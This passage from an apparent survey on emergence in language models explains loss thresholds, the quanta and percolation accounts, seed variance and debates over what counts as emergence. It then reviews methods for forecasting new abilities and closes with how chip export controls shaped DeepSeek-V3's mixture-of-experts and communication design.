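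Du and colleagues checked the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat above a loss of 2.2 and rose below it. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, improved before the threshold as well as after it. They argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean that a model has become better at the task, and they are correct. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its confidence evenly gets a better score, 0.75, without being any more likely to pick the right answer.

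They did not run this check on the mathematics problems, where an answer still earns a point only if all of it is right, so Schaeffer's objection may apply there. Also, only the start of the improvement is sudden. Below 2.2, the scores rise gradually.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in transformers that had to recall number sequences from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes learned to resume a sequence at nearly the same loss, except for the smallest, which learned to at a somewhat higher loss. The loss at which models learned to continue a sequence already under way was different, so there is no single loss at which abilities in general appear.

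Loss is a better measure than size, but a loss threshold doesn't by itself explain why abilities appear. The figure of 2.2 depends on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens, and it doesn't identify what a model learns at that point. Du and colleagues guess that the four late tests are simply harder. Format can't fully explain the difference, since one of the early tests also consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

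### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses how loss can fall smoothly if abilities arrive one at a time. It proposes that a language model learns a very large number of separate skills, called *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list, and the model either has it or doesn't. In this account, some quanta are useful far more often than others, and the model learns the most useful first.

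Number the skills from the most to the least used. Michaud and colleagues assume that the share of text that calls on skill $k$ follows a power law,

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill cuts the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the text that needs it. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

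$$L_n = a\sum_{k \le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

Replacing the last sum with an integral gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

This has the form of a scaling law, where $a$ is the irreducible loss. Each skill appears abruptly, but affects such a small share of the text that the average loss looks smooth.

Model size and data both limit $n$, the number of skills a network can learn. If every skill takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ skills, and the removable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If the network needs $\tau$ examples to learn a skill and has $D$ examples in total, the last skill it learns is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. The number of skills then grows only as $(D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, because each further skill is rarer than the one before.

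To see how the two limits interact, take $\alpha = 1$, 100 examples per skill and 1,000 parameters per skill. (These numbers are for illustration.)

| Training examples | Parameters | Skills the data allow | Skills the parameters allow | Skills learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 7 | 100 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 77 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 77 | 100 | 77 |

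In the first row, data are the *binding constraint*, the limit that would raise output most if it were loosened, so using five times as many parameters changes nothing. In the third row, parameters are the binding constraint. In both cases, the budget limits how far down the list the network gets, so it doesn't learn the rare skills. The order of the list depends on the training text. If a developer adds worked sums to the training data, addition moves up the list and the ability appears in a smaller model.

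*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this reasoning to developers who are running out of fresh text. Training on the same text again doesn't supply new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is. The table's sharp switch between limits is too simple, though. Michaud and colleagues point out that larger networks learn more from the same data, so in practice extra parameters can partly make up for a shortage of text.

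They tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. Parity suits the test because, as with Bar-Yam's three bits, knowing only two of them doesn't help. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. As the researchers increased the size of the network or the amount of data, the network learned the subtasks one by one, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but it isn't evidence that language has the same structure, since the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the task.

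The results for real language models are mixed. In the Pythia family of open models, the loss on some tokens drops at one model size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on a single skill. For most tokens, the loss falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on several skills, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They also grouped tokens by which parameters the model would adjust to predict them better, and treated each group as a skill. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result is consistent with the theory's prediction of −1.08 but is only weak evidence for it.

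Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Rival accounts also produce power laws. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, and finds that the Domino model better matches the relation between two of the published exponents, though neither model fits everything. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that a scaling law may summarise how models behave without fully explaining why.

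The quanta model gives a reason why improvement looks sudden on some tasks and not on others. Performance improves gradually on a task that draws on skills models learn at widely different points as they grow. It improves all at once if the task depends on a single skill, or on several learned at about the same point. When a task requires every one of its skills, a model fails at it until it learns the rarest one. A model might learn early to add single digits and line up columns, but still get most long sums wrong until it learns to carry.

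Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with $l$ sequential steps could require a network with at least about $l$ layers, since each layer works on the output of the one before. If so, a shallower network would fail no matter how much it was trained.

### When separate regularities join up

In Michaud's account, skills are independent of one another, but real skills probably aren't. Percolation theory deals with pieces that become useful by connecting. Physicists developed it to describe how fluid gets through porous rock. A few open pores lead nowhere, but as their number grows, it reaches a point where they connect into a path through the rock.

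Suppose that a learner reads sentences that each pair one of 900 objects with one of 400 properties. Draw a line for every pair it has seen. If two objects share a property, they may well be of the same kind, and what holds for one becomes a reasonable guess about the other. At first the lines form small clusters and such guesses don't reach far. Now let $q$ be the fraction of the 360,000 possible pairs that the learner has seen, chosen at random. A property leads on to about $900q$ objects, and an object to about $400q$ properties. A chain of connections keeps growing if

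$$900q \times 400q > 1$$

which means $q > 1/600$, or 600 pairs. Below that number, every cluster stays small. With 1,200 pairs, only a third of one per cent of the total, about 69 per cent of the objects belong to a single cluster. The learner has merely doubled its stock of facts, but it can now make guesses about most of the objects from what it knows of the others.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this idea to transformers that learn a formal language, an artificial one with exact rules. Performance on narrower tasks began to rise suddenly once the network had learned the grammar and which objects go with which properties. The percolation model predicted how that point would shift when the researchers changed the structure of the data.

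Of the accounts here, this one is closest to a phase transition in the physicist's sense, with a control variable and a calculable critical value. It is also consistent with a bend like the one Du and colleagues found, because the large cluster grows continuously from nothing. However, calculating the critical value requires a list of objects and properties, which experimenters have for a language they invented but nobody has for ordinary text. Near the critical point, a modest shortage of data can leave most of what the learner knows unconnected, whereas in the quanta model a shortage removes only the rarest skills.

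### Two outcomes behind one average

Finally, jumps can come from luck. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in a random order, both set by a number called the *seed*. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models of different sizes on addition, changing only the seed between runs of the same size, and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer sums, others didn't, and few fell in between.

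Suppose a successful run scores 95 per cent and a failed one 5 per cent, and the chance of success is 10 per cent for a small model, 50 per cent for a medium one and 90 per cent for a large one. The average score then rises steadily with size, from 14 to 50 to 86 per cent. But a laboratory that trains only one model of each size has an 81 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 5 to 95 per cent. The study found this contrast, with some seeds producing smooth curves as models grew and others sharp ones.

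The jump is real here, unlike one created by the metric, because a model in one group can do something that a model in the other can't. The probability of success still grows smoothly. The average misleads in the opposite direction from an all-or-nothing score, since it suggests a half-competent model when few such models exist. The small grokking networks in the previous section behaved similarly, in that a stronger weight penalty changed how often they learned to generalise.

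Variation between random seeds is also a problem for the other accounts. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp drops in loss they saw on single tokens could be noise of this kind, and that finding out would take several training runs at each model size. Those runs would be barely affordable for the largest models. It is unknown whether the largest models' abilities fall into two groups in the same way.

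### Whether a jump counts as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues would not call any of this emergence on the strength of scores alone. They ask for a reorganisation inside the network that permits a shorter description of how it works, and they list five kinds of evidence for one:

- growth in the number of parts brings a new organisation
- the system passes through a critical point
- the model uses compressed representations
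- it finds a new set of basic elements to encode what it knows
- it can apply what it learned on one task to a different one

They also doubt the comparison with boiling water. Boiling water involves changing one variable, temperature, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters with a large amount of human text. It also isn't clear that the models before and after a jump are in different phases.

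On these grounds, Krakauer and colleagues see an emergent capability in the image-recognising networks studied by Guth and Ménard. As such networks grow, their error on new examples can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Guth and Ménard found that at the peak the statistics of the network's weights changed from one mathematical form to another, which suggests a new way of encoding images. Double descent by itself doesn't qualify, because ordinary linear regression shows it too. Krakauer and colleagues also count a finding about syntax as a candidate, since a sharp fall in loss coincided with a new internal structure for grammar. They consider OthelloGPT's apparent map of the board unproven.

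Krakauer and colleagues are most sceptical about the benchmark scores that began the dispute. To count as emergent, the abilities would have to be new, general, absent from smaller models and not the product of memorised text or other short cuts, and they think nobody has conclusively verified any of this. Some celebrated abilities proved fragile when researchers varied the questions. Krakauer and colleagues also separate capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. A calculator has many capabilities, but it can't use one to work out another. In their view, language models have at best shown emergent capabilities, not emergent intelligence.

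A jump in scores and an internal reorganisation can be the same event, and researchers have watched this happen. When a network groks modular addition, its test score climbs as a circuit that adds angles replaces memorised sums. Someone who understands this circuit can predict the network's answers without knowing its weights, which is what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. A late jump is therefore a good reason to look inside a network, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has reorganised. Some transformers grok only by connecting facts to circuits they already had, and a network of 175 billion parameters may not have learned to add the way a tiny one did.

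A second reply is that, for some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a jump in ability counts as emergence. Krakauer and colleagues are right that a program that starts working when someone adds its last line has not displayed emergence, even though it now works. But a regulator worried about a dangerous ability needs to know when it will arrive, and a sudden jump is just as inconvenient if its cause is ordinary.

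Recent attempts to find reorganisation in large models are not yet convincing. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared the internal states of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they reasoned step by step. On legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It stayed at 501 on mathematics and hardly changed on science. Anderson calls the drop on legal problems a phase transition. But two model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, and the models came from different releases (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1), so size may not be the only cause.

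Other theorists have moved the word "emergence" further from its earlier uses. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) say that intelligence emerges only if performance approaches a limit as data, model size and training steps all grow without end. By their analysis, designs like GPT-2 meet this condition and designs like GPT-1 don't. The condition is about which designs can keep growing stably. A design could meet it without any ability appearing suddenly at some finite size, and it doesn't concern a shorter description of the network.

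## How far a new ability can be predicted before it appears

Before training a larger model, a laboratory may want to predict the model's average loss, its score on a particular task such as writing a working program, and when in training that ability will appear. Researchers predict loss much better than the other two, and an accurate forecast of loss is not enough to predict either of them.

### Average loss

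Predicting even loss takes more care than the formula suggests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. The result depended most on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible; a rough one appeared with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. The search matters most for small models, because fewer settings bring them close to their best loss: 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters, against 28.1 per cent at 134 million. It is also more practical for small models, since one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

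The law held for models roughly ten times larger than those it came from. Much further out, a forecast depends mostly on $L_\infty$, the loss that no amount of compute removes, and small models give little information about it. Take two made-up curves, where $x$ is compute as a multiple of the smallest model's:

$$1.5 + 1.5\,x^{-0.05} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.0 + x^{-0.077}$$

From $x = 1$ to $x = 100$ the two curves differ by at most about 0.01, so they would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. At $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ they give 2.25 and 2.35. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when comparing two places to put a standard component in a transformer. One design eventually overtook the other if each had its own $L_\infty$, but not if they shared one.

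### From loss to a named task

The obvious next step is to fit a second curve, from loss to the score on a task. A common choice is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ is the model's error on held-out text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used such curves. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend at all.

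On one set of questions, changing the held-out text from web text to program code also reversed which of two training collections appeared better. On another set, CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one research group's models but rose and fell in another's, although both groups had trained on the same collection. The groups used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices.

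The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that better measurement may raise it. Some failures had simple causes. For example, one task seemed to have no trend in one group's models because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Still, anyone who relies on such a curve first has to show that it holds for the task and set-up in question.

Loss is still a good guide to ability when comparing models trained on the same data. For such models, the match that Du and colleagues found between loss and ability also holds across different designs, according to later evidence that the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on. Researchers can therefore use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. If they also change the training data, equal loss no longer implies equal ability.

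### Bringing the threshold forward

A fitted curve is no help when every existing model scores at chance, because a flat line gives no sign of where it will bend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to make small models bend early. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, here on examples of a single task. In the terms of the quanta model, it moves the skills that the task needs up the list. The procedure has four steps:

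1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, all of which fail at the task when they get only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data. The more data, the weaker the model that can learn the task.
3. For each amount of data $D$, find the loss $E$ at which scores begin to rise, and fit a curve to how $E$ changes with $D$.
4. Follow that curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict where a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

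The two formulas are

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $L$ is the model's loss and the other letters are fitted constants. The first describes a flat line that starts to rise when the loss drops below $E$.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold differed from the true one by at most 0.1 in loss. They then discarded the later copies to see how early the prediction could have worked. For exam questions and school mathematics, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold, but for questions of common sense and grammar it required models that had used about half. Three-digit addition appeared between GPT-3's two largest versions, which differed 13-fold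 in parameters, so even a prediction that worked from a quarter of the compute would not have covered that gap.

An error of 0.1 in loss is also large when converted into model size. In a harder test, Snell and colleagues predicted when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of them. The forecast put the threshold at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which they translated into about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a factor of nearly three in model size. They had no larger Llama 2 model on which to check the forecast.

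They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out something already there. They also expect the method to work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Using other developers' models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models instead of training new ones. The models came from 21 families, each consisting of one developer's design at several sizes. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduced each model's scores to a few weighted averages, which is a coarse-graining in the sense used earlier. Three of these averages captured about 97 per cent of the variation between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80 per cent.

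Write $S_m$ for the summary of model $m$, $C_m$ for its training compute and $f$ for its family. The method assumes that

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m \approx \sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and the Greek letters inside the formulas are fitted constants. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general capability, but they all share the second formula. A forecaster can therefore fit it to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family.

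Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks came from Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities and included three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The scores followed smooth curves, and the forecasts had a much lower mean squared error than those based on training compute alone. The researchers also published their formulas before newer models came out. Four months later they tested the formulas on 20 of the newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and report that the predictions held up. A forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent was also accurate, but that test held out only one or two models.

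The method often located the rise using models that scored only slightly above chance. If all the models score at chance, there is no slope to fit. The method also predicts how the average model with a given summary will perform. Forecasts that start from compute face a further difficulty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 study, notes that models with similar training compute differ widely after *post-training*, the further training that developers do before release. It therefore estimates the upper boundary of what models reach with a given amount of compute, which is more useful than the average to anyone worried about a dangerous ability.

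### Following an expert's solution

A model that cannot finish a hard problem may still give a good next step a high probability. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this to get a signal before scores begin to rise, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They ran expert solutions through a model and recorded, at each token, the probabilities it gave to the possible next tokens. One measure is how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely. They averaged each of ten such measures with eight sets of weights (some emphasising rare tokens), which gave 80 *proxy metrics*.

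Researchers tested forecasts by fitting curves to the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model and predicting its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, forecasts from proxy metrics missed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one set of easy science questions their forecast missed by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss missed by 0.1.

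The 18-fold extrapolation is within the training of a single model, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether the curves hold for larger models. In another test, they used models with as few as 4 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a model with 1 billion parameters would perform after training on them. They put more than 85 per cent of the pairs in the right order. Such a ranking helps a developer choose training text, but it does not predict what the larger model will be able to do.

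| Method | What it requires | Longest tested reach | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples of the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute, depending on the task | Within 0.1 of the threshold loss |
| Public models (Ruan and colleagues) | Scores for many models, some above chance | From 47 weaker models to 30 stronger ones, then 20 newer ones | Much lower than forecasts from compute |
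| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions to the task | 18 times further through one training run | 2.4 points on average |

### When an ability will form

The most detailed attempt to predict timing concerns *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, a model with this ability predicts "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Induction depends on two attention heads, parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A *previous-token head* records which token came just before each token. An *induction head* uses those records to find the earlier "Mrs" and copy what followed. The previous-token head forms first, so it can serve as an early sign of induction.

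In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language that often repeated itself. Howe used an alarm to predict when each model would learn to use this repetition. It went off when the strength of the model's previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one, passed a fixed value. The ability counted as present once repetition greatly improved the model's predictions, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the abilities formed (the rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training needed for the ability to form.

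A threshold on training loss, chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible, had the same rank correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Loss drops sharply when the ability forms, so this threshold mostly detected the ability when it was already forming. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is useful.

Howe used half the runs to set a 300-step window for each forecast, and the ability formed inside that window in all 15 remaining runs. Someone who knew only the range of steps at which the ability formed across all 30 runs would need a 1,750-step window to be as reliable. With the rule fixed in advance, the ability also formed inside the window in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different language.

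A forecast also has to avoid false alarms. Howe trained 15 networks that could not develop induction, some because their language never repeated itself and some because they had only one layer, and the alarm did not fire for any of them. Howe then built a language to cause false alarms, in which knowing the previous token is useful even without repetition. Networks trained on this language developed the previous-token head whether or not they could develop induction, and the simple alarm fired in all 10 runs where they could not.

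These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required some improvement in copying at the same moment. On this language, the combined alarm matched the order of the 10 successful runs exactly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, it never fired in the 33 runs where the ability could not form. However, an alarm that fired falsely in 9 per cent of such runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms in 33.

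The fixed warning of 975 steps did not hold when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule, which puts the ability at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, worked better. After an alarm at step 5,000, this rule predicts that the ability will form at step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was right in all five runs at a learning rate that Howe had not used before, though nobody has explained the proportion.

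This is careful work, but it is one author's preprint about one ability in small models. Howe registered the predictions in the project's own public repository, not with an independent body. The previous-token head also formed before induction in larger public models of up to about a billion parameters, but each set-up has only one run, so researchers can't tell from these models whether the alarm predicts when induction will form in an individual run. A leading laboratory also has only one run per set-up, and no matching runs in which the ability was blocked. Above all, researchers already knew induction's precursor, and they know of none for most of the abilities that worry people.

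### Warnings from tipping points

Research on tipping points offers signals that might not require a known precursor. A system close to a threshold often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called *critical slowing down*. Suppose that $x_t$ is the system's distance from its resting state, and that

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + \text{noise}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, half of a disturbance is gone after one step. At 0.9 that takes about 7 steps, and at 0.99 about 69. Each state also resembles the one before it more closely, since the correlation between them is $\lambda$. The variance is proportional to $1/(1 - \lambda^2)$, which rises from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50. An observer could therefore see the threshold approaching without knowing what lies beyond it. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), which adapts the idea to electricity grids, lists earlier uses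 in ecology, climate science and the study of epileptic seizures.

Percolation has a similar warning sign. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, place "observers" at random points in a network to monitor its local connections. From these they calculate the network's susceptibility, which rises strongly near the point where a giant cluster forms. In the earlier example of 900 objects and 400 properties, the threshold is 600 known pairs. The average object belongs to a cluster of about 1.3 objects at 300 pairs and about 5.3 objects at 540 pairs. Someone measuring cluster sizes would notice the change, although the threshold is blurred in a finite network. But they would need a list of connections to measure the clusters or calculate the threshold, and they would not have one for ordinary text.

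These signals can't be transferred directly to larger models. Slow recovery is a property of one system followed over time, but a model with 70 billion parameters is trained from scratch, not developed from the one with 7 billion. And if a jump comes only from all-or-nothing scoring, the network has no threshold that would slow its recovery.

Within one training run the comparison is more reasonable, but still imperfect. The theory assumes a system near rest that drifts slowly towards its threshold, whereas training constantly pushes the weights and often changes the learning rate, which also alters the noise. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) does report a jump in susceptibility early in training, as correlated neurons join into one large cluster. But the transition fades as models get larger, so the signal would be weakest in the largest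 models, which are the ones people most want to forecast.

Most other evidence comes from grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a signal calculated from the shape of the loss around the current weights. On a task that turns simple commands into sequences of actions, the signal rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. In the slowest of these runs, it rose after 2.6 per cent of the training needed to generalise. But only one run failed to grok, so this test provides almost no evidence about false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) included 12 runs that didn't grok and 5 that did. As expected, it found that a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

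Simpler signals can come too late or stop working. According to *ILDR* (2026), the weight norm usually shifts during or after the transition. In Howe's grokking experiments, an alarm based on the norm worked on ordinary runs, but its median warning fell to zero when the training method held the norm fixed. Another of Howe's alarms, which needed no information about the task, had largely been detecting the experimenter's changes to training. It at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a second test it fired on new runs that never generalised.

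A signal can also appear early without indicating what is coming. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), a measure based on the theory of such transitions distinguished an altered image model from a normal one within 25 batches of training data, while the difference in their losses was still within noise. The altered model went on to group images more accurately, so someone who had treated the signal as a sign of damage would have stopped a useful change.

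Researchers could test for slow recovery more directly by slightly disturbing a network's weights at intervals during training and measuring how long its loss took to return to its previous course. They would do the same in matched runs where the ability could not form. If recovery slowed only before the ability appeared, and did so at several learning rates, the analogy with tipping points would have real support.

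### Abilities nobody has named

Every successful forecast concerned a known ability. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, benchmark curves require scores, proxy metrics require expert solutions, and Howe's alarm requires a precursor. A laboratory can extend these methods by listing the abilities it fears and testing small models for each, but it can't show that the list is complete.

General capability gives some guidance beyond the list. Since a few summary measures explain most differences between models on existing benchmarks, a forecaster can expect a more capable model to do better on a new test that resembles the old ones. But the 97 per cent that Ruan and colleagues report is the share of variation explained on the benchmarks they chose, so it puts no limit on abilities those benchmarks don't measure. An unexplained signal during training is a good reason to pause and run more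 tests, but on present evidence it can't show which ability is forming, or whether one is forming at all.

The strongest prediction about abilities no one has named applies to a new model that will be trained on the same data and to the same loss as one already studied, for example because a laboratory has found a cheaper design. If equal loss implies equal ability when the data stay fixed, the new model should have no basic abilities, named or unnamed, that the old one lacks, though post-training could still bring out different ones. This prediction no longer applies if the planned loss is lower than that of any existing model, or if the data change. Even a forecast of the loss that is accurate to two decimal places then gives no reason to rule out unexpected abilities.

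## How shortages of chips, data and power redirect AI development

Every forecast of a model's loss assumes that the developer can get the chips, text and electricity to train it. When one of these runs short, the developer can look for a method that needs less of it. Economists call this search *induced innovation*. As an input becomes scarcer and more expensive, inventors gain more by saving it, so they put more effort into finding ways to use less.

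### Recovering from a shortage

The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory's output $Y$ depends on chips $K$ and engineering work $L$:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{KL}$. In this example, both inputs start at 1, so output is 1, and then the number of chips falls by half.

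| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output with the same engineering | Engineering needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1.7 times as much |
| 1 | 71% | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 67% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, extra engineers bring output closer to its old level but never fully restore it. A technique that gets twice as much from each chip restores it at any elasticity, so it is most valuable where chips are hardest to replace.

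The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* describes a price effect that draws innovation towards scarce inputs. A market-size effect draws it towards abundant ones, because an invention that works with an abundant input has more uses. In the simplest version of the model, the price effect is stronger when $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs, is below 1.

Scarcity can change the direction of innovation without increasing the amount. Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* shows that a shortage of workers encourages technological advance if the technology strongly saves labour, and discourages it if the technology makes each extra worker more valuable. The same applies to chips. A shortage increases the incentive to develop arithmetic with shorter numbers, because such arithmetic saves chips. It reduces the incentive to look for training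 methods that help only on very large clusters, since those methods make each extra chip more valuable.

### Moderate limits and severe ones

The management review *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* (Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, 2019) covered 145 studies of how rules, deadlines and scarce resources affect inventiveness. It proposed an inverted U, in which moderate limits help creativity and severe ones hurt it.

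The evidence collected on scarce resources is mixed. Firms with money and staff to spare spent more on research, applied for more patents and launched more products. Other studies found that spare resources made managers complacent and less willing to explore. Entrepreneurs who couldn't raise money found new uses for what they had. In one study, just thinking about scarcity made people less likely to fixate on a familiar solution.

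The curve is plausible but hard to test on an AI company, because nobody knows where the curve peaks. In the minority game and the grokking experiments, researchers found the best setting by trying many. Without such a search, a writer can call a limit moderate if the company succeeds and severe if it fails. Many of the benefits of constraint also involve coming up with ideas, and an AI laboratory needs chips to test them.

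### What the export controls restricted

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 chip that complied with the rules. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, the link between H800s in the same server carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900, and the chip was slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, notes that the H800 matched the H100 at the arithmetic language models do use. The US government banned exports of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

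So the first rules limited communication between chips, but not the speed of each chip. The number of chips was limited too. DeepSeek had designed a network for up to 16,384 processors, but Zhao and colleagues report that it installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

### How DeepSeek saved each resource

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A *mixture-of-experts* layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, which reduces the arithmetic and therefore the number of chips needed. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

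A mixture-of-experts model also needs more bandwidth between chips, which the export rules had made scarce, because a token's experts may sit on different chips. DeepSeek spread 256 experts over eight servers and sent each token to eight experts. Eight experts picked at random would sit on 5.3 servers on average. Data moved between servers at only about 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 inside one, so DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. Each token crosses the slow network once per server and reaches any other experts there over the faster internal links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates that a token could use up to 13 experts with the same communication overhead as 8.

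Communication between DeepSeek's chips took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one and then the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds in batches of text from both ends of the network, so that the chips can compute for one batch while they exchange data for another. The company also avoided a common way of splitting each layer across several chips, because it needs a lot of traffic over the restricted link. The drawback of these measures was that up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled messages instead of doing calculations.

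While it writes, a language model keeps a record in memory of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 compresses this record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The saving matters mostly when people use the model, not during its main training.

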